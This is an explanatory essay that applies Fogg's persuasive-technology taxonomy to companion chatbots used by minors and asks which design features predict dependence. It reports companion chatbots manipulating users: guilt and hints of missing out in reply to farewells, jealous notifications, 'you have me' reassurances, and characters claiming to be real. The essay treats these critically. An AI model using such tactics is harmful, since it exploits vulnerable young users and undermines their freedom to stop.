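# Fogg's persuasive-technology framework and companion chatbots for minors: which design features predict dependence

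## Companion chatbots, their young users, and what dependence means

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. Two well-known examples are Character.AI, where users talk with fictional characters and imitations of celebrities, and Replika, which is marketed as a personal friend or partner. Many children and teenagers have tried such products, and parents, researchers and legislators worry that some of them come to need the chatbot and can no longer freely choose to stop using it. One tool for studying this worry is the framework that the Stanford researcher B. J. Fogg published in 2003 for persuasive technology, meaning interactive products designed to change attitudes or behaviour without coercion. It lists the ways such products work. It is an open question whether his list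 identifies the features that make young users dependent on a companion chatbot, because he wrote it when people still wrote a program's messages in advance.

A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces a likely continuation of a given text. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing. It repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct prediction more probable. Developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its replies, until the continuation is usually a helpful answer or a line in character. When a user sends a message, the model receives it along with the conversation so far and, usually, hidden instructions from the company, such as a description of the character to play. The model builds its reply one fragment at a time. Nobody writes the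 reply in advance, and the same message may get a different one another day. Many apps also store notes about the user and feed them back into the model, which lets a character mention an exam the user had last week.

Because the replies read like a person's, users easily anthropomorphize the chatbot, attributing human feelings, thoughts or intentions to it. Product design can encourage this. When the American advocacy group Common Sense Media tested companion apps for its *Social AI Companions*, the characters often claimed to be "real", to have feelings, and to eat or sleep.

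General assistants such as ChatGPT count as companion chatbots when people turn to them for company. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), Torney told a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of Common Sense Media that a general chatbot is a companion when people use it for emotional or mental health support. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research group at Elon University, likewise defines companion users by what they do with a language model. Excluding general assistants would leave out the AI tool many minors use most. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 40% of American respondents aged 9 to 17 named ChatGPT as their most-used AI tool, and no dedicated companion app was among the common answers. One child wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend." But companionship accounts for little of ChatGPT's overall use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases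 Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. Only some ChatGPT users should therefore be counted as companion users.

### How many minors use them

The most quoted figure is that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion. It comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report for Common Sense Media based on a survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Robb and Mann told respondents that companions are "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and gave Character.AI and Replika as examples. They said ChatGPT or Claude could count if someone used them as companions, but homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions did not. On that definition, 52% of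 teenagers used companions at least a few times a month and 13% used them daily.

The 72% is probably somewhat high as a measure of companionship. In Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, the researcher Jacqueline Nesi thinks the numbers may be slightly inflated because some teenagers could have counted any chatbot. Other answers in the survey are consistent with her view. Only 33% of respondents reported any social use: 18% practised conversation, 12% looked for emotional support, 12% did role-play, 9% treated the companion as a friend and 8% flirted or had a romance with it. A larger group, 46%, regarded companions as a tool or program. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), based on a survey of the same age group in autumn 2025, reports that 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional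 support or advice, which matches the first survey's figure for emotional support.

The market has also changed since Robb and Mann ran their survey. Robb notes in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a later slide presentation of the survey, that Character.AI, the most popular companion platform among teenagers, banned open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 after lawsuits.

Newer American figures include children as young as nine. Mann's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey in which Common Sense Media questioned 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used "an AI chatbot or companion", including 36% of the 9-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Among 13-year-olds, the share was 73%. In their free time, 47% of teenagers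 and 26% of the younger group used AI at least weekly, and those who had used it the day before the survey had spent about an hour on it. Because the survey grouped chatbots and companions together, these figures cover all kinds of AI chat and give only an upper limit on its use for companionship.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November on a Gallup study of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them (33%) had used AI as a companion, while 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look something up. Gault lists companionship as one of several uses without defining it further, so respondents who selected it might have meant anything from a nightly romance to an idle chat. Because the sample includes adults up to age 22, the 33% is not a figure for minors alone.

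Survey results can vary widely with the wording of the questions. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). That category is broad enough to include Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old who told NPR that he was so scared of a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. Common Sense Media found in March 2026 that 37% of young AI users had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. Some of the gap between that figure and Pew's 12% may be real growth over half a year, but much of it is probably due to the different questions and to Common Sense Media calculating its percentage among AI users only.

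### Engagement, attachment, dependence and problematic use

Engagement is how much someone uses a product, in minutes, messages, sessions or return visits. A company can measure it from its own logs, but outside researchers usually have to ask users. The hour a day in the October survey measures engagement, but it doesn't indicate whether those children would mind stopping.

Attachment to a chatbot is an emotional bond, which *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) compares to the bonds people have with family members, friends and romantic partners. Researchers measure attachment by asking people what the chatbot means to them. In a May 2026 survey of American adults who use AI for social and personal purposes, 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being, and 11% would rather talk with their AI companion than with friends or family (summarised in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital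 Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*). Such attachment need not be a problem, just as attachment to a dog need not be.

Emotional dependence goes further, in that the person feels a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. Researchers therefore ask how people would feel without it. In the Elon survey, 37% agreed with the sentence "I would feel a personal loss if I could no longer interact with AI". Asked how they would feel if personal conversations with AI ended, 24% expected to miss them a lot and 40% a little, while 36% did not expect to miss them. Each of these is a single survey question, and a person who expects to miss a chatbot might mean only that they would miss it as they would a cancelled television series. A proper dependence scale, of the kind researchers have used in month-long trials with adults, guards against reading too much into one answer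 by combining a respondent's ratings of several such statements.

Problematic use is use that damages the rest of someone's life or that the person cannot rein in. Researchers often assess it with six signs that the British psychologist Mark Griffiths set out in 2005 for addictions to behaviours such as gambling, and some have since looked for the six in teenagers' own accounts of companion chatbots. Applied to a chatbot, they look like this:

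- Salience: the user thinks about the chatbot through much of the day, even with the app closed.
- Mood change: the user opens it in order to feel better, calmer or numb.
- Tolerance: the user needs longer or more intense sessions to get the same effect.
- Withdrawal: the user becomes irritable, anxious or low when the chatbot is out of reach.
- Conflict: use collides with family, friends, school or sleep, or with the user's own wish to cut down.
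- Relapse: the user quits or cuts back, then returns to the old pattern.

Griffiths counts a behaviour as an addiction only when all six components are present. This demanding standard is sensible, because salience and mood change alone would also describe a teenager's enthusiasm for a favourite band. Conflict and relapse bear most directly on autonomy, the user's ability to decide, for their own reasons, whether and how long to use the product. A teenager who deletes an app, intending to stop, and reinstalls it two days later has lost some of that ability. Long sessions may involve no such loss, for example when a teenager talks to a character for two hours because she enjoys writing stories with it.

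In the best figures available for minors, engagement and dependence only partly overlap. Common Sense Media asked 1,032 AI users aged 9 to 17 how hard it would be to stop using AI for a month. Among daily users, 42% expected it to be somewhat or very hard, so most of the heaviest users did not. The share was 18% among weekly users and 5% among those who used AI less than once a month. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old whom NPR interviewed, has a chatbot put her tasks in order and grade her essay drafts. A student could do this every day and merely be annoyed if the service closed. Someone else might open a companion app for ten minutes each night and be unable to settle without it, but ranking the two by engagement would wrongly make the student look more dependent.

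The month-without-AI question has weaknesses as a measure of emotional dependence. The researchers' definition of AI included search summaries and writing assistants, and some of the hardship respondents expected is surely about essays, since 16% of those who used AI for homework had difficulty starting or finishing it without AI. That practical reliance is a concern too, but it involves no bond with a character. Respondents were also predicting how hard the month would be without having tried it. The results of a different question in the October survey were much less alarming. Only 4% of young people named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute, while 66% of the 9- to 12-year-olds and 32% of teenagers named YouTube. But because respondents could name only one platform, the question could not measure dependence on a second.

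### Why longer use pays

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Advertising revenue rises with time on screen, while subscriptions and purchases depend more on whether the user comes back. Conversations are also valuable to companies. Robb and Mann point out that Character.AI's terms in June 2025 gave the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use and commercialise what users typed. But every reply uses computing power, so a subscriber on a flat fee who chats all night may be less profitable than one who chats for twenty minutes. Under a flat fee, the most profitable customer is one who cannot imagine cancelling, which is closer to dependence than to engagement. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) describes the core design goal of companion apps as attachment rather than efficiency. Torney went further in his testimony, accusing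 the platforms of profiting from young people's emotional dependency. His organisation wants to keep everyone under 18 off companion apps, and an incentive does not prove that any particular designer acted on it. Still, the incentive is real, and a company can follow it without anyone intending harm, by keeping whichever version of the app retains more users.

### What it would take for a feature to predict dependence

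"This feature predicts dependence" can be a claim about correlation or cause. As a correlation, it means that people whose app has the feature, or who use the feature more, score higher on a dependence scale. That could help a school counsellor notice who might be in trouble, but a regulator could not conclude from it that removing the feature would help anyone.

In Common Sense Media's survey, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. The researchers say that AI use may make children lonelier, that lonely children may seek out AI, or that something else in their lives may cause both. The Gallup researchers gave the same warning about their finding that people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. It is also hard to tell whether a particular feature causes dependence, because users choose which features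 to use. If teenagers who customise a character turn out to be more dependent, customising may have drawn them in, or teenagers who were already attached may have been more likely to customise.

Zhao and colleagues tested the causal effect of AI use as a whole by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after participants had gone back to using AI. Because assignment was random, prior loneliness is unlikely to explain the result. But 84.4% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, and the outcome measured was loneliness, not dependence. Participants also gave up the entire product, so the researchers could not tell which feature was responsible.

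A direct test would randomly assign users to two versions of the same chatbot that differ in one feature, such as a warm or neutral tone, and compare the groups' scores on a dependence scale after some weeks. Companies already run similar experiments routinely, but they measure minutes of use or return visits. Those experiments can show that a feature increases engagement. Finding out whether it also causes dependence would require asking users how they would feel without the chatbot, or taking it away for a while and observing how they respond.

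## Fogg's taxonomy of persuasive technology

Fogg's taxonomy gives researchers a list of features they could test by comparing two versions of a chatbot that differ in only one. Fogg began the work in the early 1990s as a graduate student in experimental psychology at Stanford, when, according to MIT Technology Review, he had to prove by experiment that computers could change behaviour at all. He called the field "captology", after "computers as persuasive technology". The full taxonomy appeared in 2003 in his book *Persuasive Technology*, which covered the websites, computer games, exercise machines and electronic toys of its day.

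Fogg classifies persuasive technology by the role a computer plays for its user. A tool makes something possible or easier, a medium provides an experience, and a social actor is something people respond to somewhat as they would to a person. He called these roles the functional triad, and his earlier paper *Persuasive Computers* (1998) gives an example of each. The tool is a heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm when an exerciser's pulse leaves a chosen range. The medium is HIV Roulette, a museum exhibit where visitors make imaginary choices about sex and see how those choices would affect their risk of infection. The social actor is HB, a CD-ROM character who urges children to eat more fruit and vegetables and praises them when they do. Most products mix the roles. A companion chatbot is mainly a social actor, but its app also contains tools such as notifications and menus.

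### The seven tools

Fogg lists seven kinds of persuasive tool in the book's third chapter, and he expected a product to combine several of them.

- Reduction: making a complex task simpler, so that more people bother to do it. Fogg's example is political input, such as a website that helps voters write to their representatives.
- Tunnelling: leading the user through a set sequence of steps, with chances to persuade along the way. Fogg compares it to hiring a personal trainer, who decides which exercise comes next.
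- Tailoring: fitting what the product says to the individual user. Berdichevsky, Fogg and colleagues (2007), in *Analyzing the Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, discuss Amazon's Gold Box, a daily set of ten discounted products that Amazon chose partly from the customer's past purchases.
- Suggestion: proposing an action at the moment the user is most likely to take it. A roadside display that shows drivers their speed while they can still brake is the standard example, which Lockton (2009), in *Persuasive Lens*, includes in a collection of design patterns drawn mainly from Fogg.
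- Self-monitoring: tracking the user's own behaviour automatically. Fogg tells of Jeff, an office worker who was gaining weight and bought a heart-rate monitor. He wore it at the gym, during the day and sometimes even to bed.
- Surveillance: letting someone else observe the user's behaviour. Fogg's example is Hygiene Guard, a system of sensors that checks whether employees wash their hands. The Spokesman-Review reported that privacy advocates called it an unprecedented intrusion, while its makers defended it as a matter of public health.
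- Conditioning: using rewards, often at irregular intervals, to make a behaviour more frequent. Fogg's main example is computer games, where points, sounds and new levels reward the player for carrying on.

The boundaries between these tools are loose. In *Toward a Systematic Understanding of Suggestion Tactics in Persuasive Technologies*, Andrew, Borriello and Fogarty try to define suggestion more precisely. In their view, a plain pedometer is not a suggestion technology because it only displays a number, but one that beeps to remind its wearer to walk would be. They also treat tunnelling as an extreme form of suggestion. The personal trainer's client still receives suggestions, and possibly the only difference is that she has committed in advance to following them.

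That commitment is why tunnelling matters for autonomy. "When you enter a tunnel, you give up a certain level of self-determination," Fogg wrote, as quoted in the design blog post *Getting someone to do things in a particular order (Part 4)*. He also compared a tunnel to a roller coaster, which commits the rider to every twist once it has started. In UX Magazine's *learning programming by persuasion*, the makers of an online programming course quote the comparison with approval and say tunnelling is why users often told them that they could not stop learning once they had started. They meant this as good news, and it probably was, since the users wanted to learn programming, just as the trainer's client wants to get fit and can dismiss the trainer. Giving up control for a while need not reduce a person's autonomy if she chose the goal and can leave.

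Not all later researchers define tunnelling by this loss of control. Lecture slides from Stanford University (2011) describe it as "giving control over to an expert or guide", but some studies count any programme that delivers its content in a fixed order as tunnelling. Under the second definition, a course of weekly lessons qualifies even if the user can skip a month without consequence. Findings about such programmes may therefore have little bearing on products that are hard to leave.

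### Social cues

In the book's fifth chapter, Fogg turns to computers as social actors. He argues that people respond socially to a machine when it gives them cues that they associate with living things. There are five types, which Stibe (2015), in *Advancing Typology of Computer Supported Influence*, summarises with examples:

- Physical cues: a face, eyes, a body or movement.
- Psychological cues: a personality, feelings, or a similarity to the user.
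- Language: speech, praise, or the ability to recognise what the user says.
- Social dynamics: the habits of dealing with others, such as conversing in turn and returning favours.
- Social roles: positions such as doctor, teacher or another figure of authority.

Fogg opens the chapter with a neighbour's call to the police about a man screaming "I'm going to kill you!" inside a house. Officers found him alone, shouting at his computer. According to *Persuasive Technology*, such responses are "instinctive rather than rational", and people can't fully control them. Fogg also admits that no study had shown exactly how computers trigger them, so the claim that they are hardwired was his best explanation rather than a finding.

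However, there was good evidence that the responses occur. In 1997 Fogg and his Stanford colleague Clifford Nass published an experiment on flattery in which 41 people worked on a task with a computer. One group received praise that they believed reflected their performance, a second received praise that the researchers had told them was unrelated to it, and a third received neutral feedback. Both praised groups enjoyed the task more, thought they had done better and judged the computer more favourably than the third group did, and knowing that the praise was unrelated to their performance made little difference. MIT Technology Review also describes an experiment by Fogg in which people were willing to do more work for a computer that flattered them.

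This result suggests that reminding users "this is only a program" may not cancel the effect of a product's praise. However, the participants spent one session with a computer that had a small stock of prepared remarks. The experiment showed that flattery makes people like a machine more and perhaps keep working with it, but it did not test whether they would miss the machine afterwards.

Andrew and colleagues describe a 30-day trial in which Timothy Bickmore's group tested an animated exercise adviser. Some participants used a "relational" version with social and emotional skills, some used a version without them, and others were in a control group. The relational adviser did not get people to exercise significantly more than the non-relational one, but its users reported a significantly greater desire to continue working with it. That desire falls short of emotional dependence, but it is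 closer to it than minutes of use are.

### Where social facilitation belongs

Social facilitation is the tendency to do more of something when others are present, watching or doing it too. Fogg covers it in his discussion of mobile and connected products, five chapters after the seven tools, and does not count it as one of them. He groups it with other kinds of influence that a network makes possible, such as comparing oneself with others, conforming to a group and learning from people who have already succeeded. He illustrates the last with QuitNet.com, a website where people trying to quit smoking could follow the example of others.

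All of these depend on other people whom the user can see or hear about through the product. This separates social facilitation from the social cues of the fifth chapter, where the computer itself seems to be the other party. A runner might speed up because her friends are logging their runs or because an animated coach praises her, but in the second case she is responding to the program rather than to other people. Calling both features "social" risks confusing two different explanations for why a person keeps using an app.

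### The behaviour model and the 28 principles

Fogg wrote in the book's last chapter that some of its frameworks would probably change, and two additions appeared in 2009. The first was his own behaviour model. Owings, in *The Fogg Behavior Model for Persuasive Design*, quotes him as saying that for a behaviour to occur, a person must be sufficiently motivated, be able to perform it, and encounter a trigger, all at the same time. Later accounts, such as Faludi, Mugge and Bakker's textbook chapter *Behavior Change*, call the trigger a prompt.

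A pill bottle that Fogg described to MIT Technology Review shows how motivation, ability and prompts work together. Its cap glows and plays music when a dose is due, and the signals grow more insistent if the patient ignores them. The patient already wants to stay well and can easily swallow a pill, so only a timely prompt is missing. Fogg said that such caps raised the share of patients who took their medicine as directed from 50% to between 80% and 90%. The prompt would fail if the patient were out of the house without the bottle, because they would be unable to take the pill. Motivation and ability can also partly make up for each other, since people will do something easy with little motivation but need a strong reason to do something hard.

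The model helps designers find out why people are not doing something, but it is harder to test. Unless motivation and ability were measured beforehand, researchers can always attribute a failed prompt to one of them being too low. The model also explains single actions, such as opening an app at a given moment, so it describes engagement but not dependence.

The second addition was the persuasive systems design model, by the Finnish information-systems researchers Harri Oinas-Kukkonen and Marja Harjumaa. It contains 28 principles in four groups of seven, which *A Review of Persuasive Principles in Mobile Apps for Chronic Arthritis Patients* explains as follows. Primary task support helps users carry out the task itself. Dialogue support is feedback from the system, such as praise and reminders, that moves users towards the intended behaviour. Social support draws on other people. System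 credibility support makes the product more believable.

This arrangement places four of Fogg's seven tools, tunnelling, reduction, tailoring and self-monitoring, under primary task support. Suggestion falls under dialogue support, alongside praise, rewards, liking and the adoption of a social role, several of which come from Fogg's chapter on social actors. Social facilitation falls under social support. Conditioning remains mostly as the principle of rewards, and surveillance has no principle of its own. The new grouping is arguably better suited to a product that talks, because it groups well-timed proposals and praise as things the system says to the user. But it still assumes that someone can identify a product's features by inspecting it, which becomes a problem when a language model writes the replies.

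### Intentions, outcomes and children

Fogg defines persuasion by intent rather than outcome. A rainstorm makes people buy umbrellas, he writes in *Persuasive Computers*, but it does not persuade them, because nobody meant it to. Computers have no intentions either, so a computer counts as persuasive only if people create, distribute or adopt it in order to change attitudes or behaviour. Fogg identifies three sources of this intent. The first is the designer, as with a video game meant to teach children good health habits. The second is someone who passes the product on, such as a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser hoping he will become more organised. The third is the user, as when someone buys a calorie counter to change her own eating.

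If a company keeps whichever version of an app retains the most users, some of them may become dependent even though nobody intended it. On a strict reading of the definition, this dependence is a result of persuasion only to the extent that the company intended the longer use that led to it.

Fogg's ethics are broader than his definition because they cover intentions, methods and outcomes. Berdichevsky and colleagues hold designers responsible for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted, intended or not. Their example is a wristwatch that encourages runners to keep going. Its designer should warn users about the risks of vigorous exercise and, preferably, make the watch discourage them from pushing themselves too hard. They also give users some responsibility, arguing that someone who plays a slot machine should think about the predictable outcome of gambling beyond their means.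 This seems fair for an adult who knows what the machine is for, but it is much less convincing for a 12-year-old.

Fogg rejects deception and coercion altogether. He calls conditioning and surveillance red flags, meaning that they may be acceptable but require closer inspection. He also considers it unethical to exploit the vulnerability of certain groups, of which children are the most obvious. Smashing Magazine's *The Ethics Of Persuasion* (2018) adds that children may be unable to detect persuasive tactics. Fogg did not object to persuading children as such, as his fruit-and-vegetable CD-ROM shows. The 2007 paper also presents Relate for Teens favorably, a program meant to help teenagers manage their feelings and avoid violence. Its makers explained its aims to the teenagers and kept each user's record private from teachers and the company.

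Fogg also lists six reasons why persuasion by computer deserves special ethical attention. The novelty of a product can hide its persuasive purpose, and people may trust it because computers have a good reputation. A program can persist endlessly, and it controls how the user can respond. It can affect a user's emotions without being affected by them, and it cannot take responsibility for the consequences. A human friend who notices that someone is upset about saying goodbye may relent or feel guilty, but a program with a prepared farewell message repeats it regardless.

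Critics think Fogg's exclusion of coercion does not go far enough. In Pacific Standard's *The Invisible, Manipulative Power of Persuasive Technology*, the computing researcher Bran Knowles objects that her field has never seriously examined whether its "persuasion" is really manipulation. Her objection applies to Fogg's own account, because he holds that social cues work through instinctive responses that people cannot fully control. A product that relies on those responses may bypass users' own reasons, and so undermine their autonomy, without coercing them.

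### Has the framework ever predicted use?

A list of persuasive features does not show whether products with more of them keep their users longer. Kelders, Kok and colleagues (2012) tested this for web-based health programmes in *Persuasive System Design Does Matter*. They searched five databases for work published up to October 2011 and included 101 articles on 83 programmes. Of the programmes, 48 dealt with mental health, 19 with chronic conditions and 16 with lifestyle changes such as losing weight. A typical programme offered new material once a week for ten weeks.

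The researchers wanted to explain adherence, which they defined as the percentage of participants who used a programme as much as its makers intended. If the makers wanted people to complete eight modules and 60 out of 100 did, adherence was 60%. Adherence averaged 50% and ranged from 1% to 93%. For each programme, the researchers recorded which of 21 principles from the 2009 model it contained. They left out the seven credibility principles because the articles seldom reported them. The average programme contained 5.6 of the 21, and some of the principles most relevant to a companion chatbot were almost absent.

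| Feature | Place in Fogg's 2003 book | Group in the 2009 model | Programmes with it, out of 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnelling | Tool | Primary task support | 75 |
| Tailoring | Tool | Primary task support | 73 |
| Reminders | No separate entry | Dialogue support | 61 |
| Suggestion | Tool | Dialogue support | 24 |
| Social role | Social cue | Dialogue support | 5 |
| Rewards | Part of conditioning | Dialogue support | 3 |
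| Praise | Social cue (language) | Dialogue support | 0 |
| Social facilitation | Connected products | Social support | 43 |

Kelders and colleagues then used multiple regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with adherence when the others are held constant. They counted how many principles from each group a programme used, rather than testing each principle separately. Each additional dialogue support principle was associated with about 9 percentage points higher adherence (p = 0.006, meaning that so strong an association would be very unlikely if there were none). Each additional social support principle was associated with about 7 points higher adherence, but this result was uncertain (p = 0.095). Primary task support had no detectable association with adherence (p = 0.41). Frequent updates, more frequent intended use and more contact with a human counsellor also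 predicted better adherence.

The data can't support the conclusion that suggestion keeps people using a product, that tunnelling does not, and that social facilitation might. Tunnelling was present in 90% of the programmes, which left few without it for comparison, and the researchers counted any fixed sequence of lessons as a tunnel. They counted social facilitation as present whenever a programme had a discussion board, even if nobody posted on it. Reminders made up nearly half of all the dialogue support they recorded, so the clearest positive result may largely reflect the effect of reminders. None of the programmes used praise, so the researchers couldn't test its effect.

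The complete regression explained 55% of the variation in adherence, but its factors included the type of illness, the type of study and contact with counsellors. The three groups of persuasive principles added only 15 percentage points after the other factors were included. *A Web-Based Intervention to Reduce Distress After Prostate Cancer Treatment*, a later study that draws on the review, wrongly attributes more than half of the variation to design features. Even the 15 points may be an overestimate, because a regression with 16 factors and at most 83 programmes will fit some patterns that are due to chance. The regression also compared existing programmes, and teams that added more dialogue support may have built better programmes in other respects.

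Still, the review is evidence that one part of the taxonomy's 2009 extension can help predict use. It concerns use that everyone involved wanted, and much of the later research has the same focus. Nabwire and Oinas-Kukkonen report in *Behavior Change Support Systems Research in the Era of Emerging Technologies* (2025) that health has remained the field's most consistent interest, although researchers have begun to build language models into behavior change systems.

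Adherence is also an unusual form of engagement because it has a target. A participant who completed eight lessons counted as a success, whether they never thought about the programme again or went on to log in forty times a day. The measure did not register use beyond what the makers intended, so it could not have detected dependence.

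## What the taxonomy predicts about a teenager's companion chatbot

Each of Fogg's tools serves a target behaviour, such as taking a pill or eating more fruit, so we must identify a companion chatbot's target behaviours before applying the taxonomy to it. A companion app has no set endpoint, such as a final lesson. Its most likely targets are opening the app again and staying in the conversation, since both help to sell subscriptions and advertising. If those are the targets, the taxonomy gives fairly clear predictions about engagement, but predictions about autonomy also require assuming that a feature which keeps a user talking makes it harder for her to stop when she wants to.

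Matching Fogg's principles to chatbot features is a matter of interpretation. He wrote about none of these products, and no experiment can settle whether a follow-up question counts as tunnelling. *Persuasive Systems Design* (Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa, 2009) criticizes his framework for not explaining how to turn its principles into software features, and careful readers could well fill in the table below differently. The table's last column gives, for each principle, a result that would count against the prediction.

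| Principle | Feature of a companion app | Expected effect on engagement | Expected cost to autonomy | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnelling | Set-up steps, role-play plots, follow-up questions | Longer sessions | The user stops later than she intended | Sessions last as long when replies end without a question |
| Suggestion | Notifications, and messages timed to boredom, distress or leaving | More return visits, slower exits | The app chooses the moment, often a weak one for the user | The same messages work as well at random times |
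| Social facilitation | Leaderboards, public characters, user communities | More use when other users are visible | Stopping means dropping out of a group | Hiding other users changes nothing |
| Reduction | Instant replies at any hour | More frequent visits | Harder options, such as ringing a friend, lose out | A short delay before each reply leaves use unchanged |
| Tailoring | Memory, customised characters | Use that lasts for more months | Leaving means losing something irreplaceable | Users stay as long with a character that remembers nothing |
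| Self-monitoring | A display of time spent | Less use among those who want to cut down | None, and probably a gain | The display leaves their use unchanged |
| Surveillance | A parent's view of the child's activity | Less use, or more guarded use | The parent's decision replaces the child's | Use stays the same when parents can see it |
| Conditioning | Streaks, affection levels, regenerated replies | Frequent checking | The user carries on after the enjoyment has gone | Predictable rewards hold users as well as irregular ones |
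| Social cues | Warmth, praise, claimed feelings | Longer conversations | The user feels guilty about leaving | A neutral character holds users as well |

Most of these tests measure engagement, so researchers would need to add a dependence scale to each comparison.

### Tunnelling

The setup of a new companion most resembles Fogg's tunnel. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, recorded scripted walk-throughs of five popular companion apps. Replika started with a long survey about the user's wishes and mental health, and Nomi led the user through creating a character. Paradot's tunnel was shorter and included a sales pitch. The app displayed a message that it was creating memories, and when the tester clicked through to see them, an offer to upgrade appeared.

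Set-up is brief and happens once, so it can't by itself keep anyone using the chatbot for months, but it may have some later effect. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa argue that people who have made a commitment are easier to persuade, and a teenager who has spent an hour choosing a character's voice and life story has made a small commitment.

Role-play plots go on for longer, and an unfinished scene gives the user a reason to come back. But the user writes half of the story and can end it whenever she likes, so whether a plot works as a tunnel depends on who decides what happens next. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their chats in a diary study. One woman's character took her to a playground in a role-play and more or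 less proposed to her. Another woman's chatbot ended an essay by thanking its "human partner" and, when she asked what it meant, invited her to become one. In both cases the software moved the relationship to its next stage, much as a tunnel moves a user to the next step.

Follow-up questions are the hardest case. Participants told Chen and Hiniker that their companions ended every turn with one. When a 19-year-old who had been feeling low said that the chatbot's words had made him feel better, the conversation could have ended naturally, but the chatbot asked him to describe the feeling further. Each question makes answering easier than any other next step. But by Fogg's own standard, this barely qualifies as a tunnel, because the user can take back any control she has given up by changing the subject in her next message or closing the app.

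Another difference probably matters more for autonomy. A personal trainer's client knows roughly what the programme is working towards and when it finishes, but a chat has no set goal or endpoint. To test whether follow-up questions keep people chatting longer than they intended, researchers could ask users beforehand how long they mean to chat, then randomly give half of them replies that end without a question. If both groups overran by the same amount, follow-up questions would not be the cause.

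### Suggestion

Fogg expected mobile phones to make suggestion more powerful, because a networked device can reach people when they have a need and can act on an offer. He illustrates the idea with Pamela, an invented student whose pocket device runs a study application. She takes the device almost everywhere and "feels a bit lost without it". Fogg mentions this in passing, as a sign of how useful the device is, but a researcher on dependence would now probably look into it further.

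The promising moments for a companion app to make a suggestion are when the user is bored, upset or about to leave. Boredom is difficult to detect from outside the conversation. The app can record when the user last opened it, but a notification sent after a day's silence is closer to a reminder than to a well-timed suggestion. The wording of a notification can still be pointed. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants visited her boyfriend in another city, her companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else.

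Distress is much easier to detect because users type it in, whereas a roadside speed display needs radar to detect when to prompt a driver. A participant who worried about ending up alone got a reassuring reply that finished with "you have me". She told Chen and Hiniker that this changed her view of the chatbot from something like a tool to something like a person. The reply presented the chatbot as the remedy when she most wanted one, without telling her to do anything.

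A goodbye gives the clearest timing for a suggestion, because it marks the message at which the session would otherwise end. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports that popular companion apps answered 37% of 1,200 real farewells with one of six manipulative tactics, including guilt and hints that the user was about to miss something. The hints fit Fogg's category of suggestion well because they propose staying to find out, while guilt fits less well because it makes leaving feel worse without proposing anything.

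The design post *Getting someone to do things in a particular order (Part 4)* notes that the most opportune moment may be best for the user or for somebody else. The speed display's timing serves both, because the driver doesn't want a crash either. But a chatbot's bedtime message may work because a tired 14-year-old is bad at refusing it.

Researchers could test suggestion properly by varying only when the messages arrive and keeping their number and wording constant. If randomly timed messages brought users back as often as well-timed ones, the messages would be working as reminders, and Fogg's emphasis on timing would be misplaced for companion chatbots.

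### Social facilitation

Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa's example of social facilitation is a learning website where students can see how many classmates are working on the same homework. In a private chat with one character, the user sees nobody else, so the taxonomy predicts no social facilitation. If teenagers become as dependent on private chats as on apps where they can see other users, other features in the taxonomy must explain it.

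Some apps do involve other people. In three of the five that Rauh and colleagues examined, users can publish characters for others to talk to. These apps display ratings and usage figures and pay in-app currency to the makers of popular characters. Linky also ranks its users on leaderboards. The principle applies in its ordinary sense here, although it may encourage users to build characters and collect points more than to confide in a chatbot.

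A companion chatbot might affect a teenager as an audience does, simply by being present. Another person's presence has an effect even when that person does nothing. People change into their own clothes faster with someone else in the room, even someone who isn't watching, and change into unfamiliar clothes more slowly. Sutskova, Senju and Smith (2023) examined whether virtual companions can have the same effect in *Cognitive Impact of Social Virtual Reality*. A text character is a less likely audience because it has no visible body, but a teenager might keep a chat open while she does her homework because it feels like company.

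In that case the principle would predict more homework, with longer use of the app as a side effect. It would not predict more talking, because when she talks to the chatbot, it is her partner, not a bystander. If the chatbot counted as "others" whenever it replied, every chat would contain social facilitation, and researchers would have no version without it for comparison. The strict reading, that facilitation requires other people, is more useful because it can be proved wrong.

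### The other tools and the social cues

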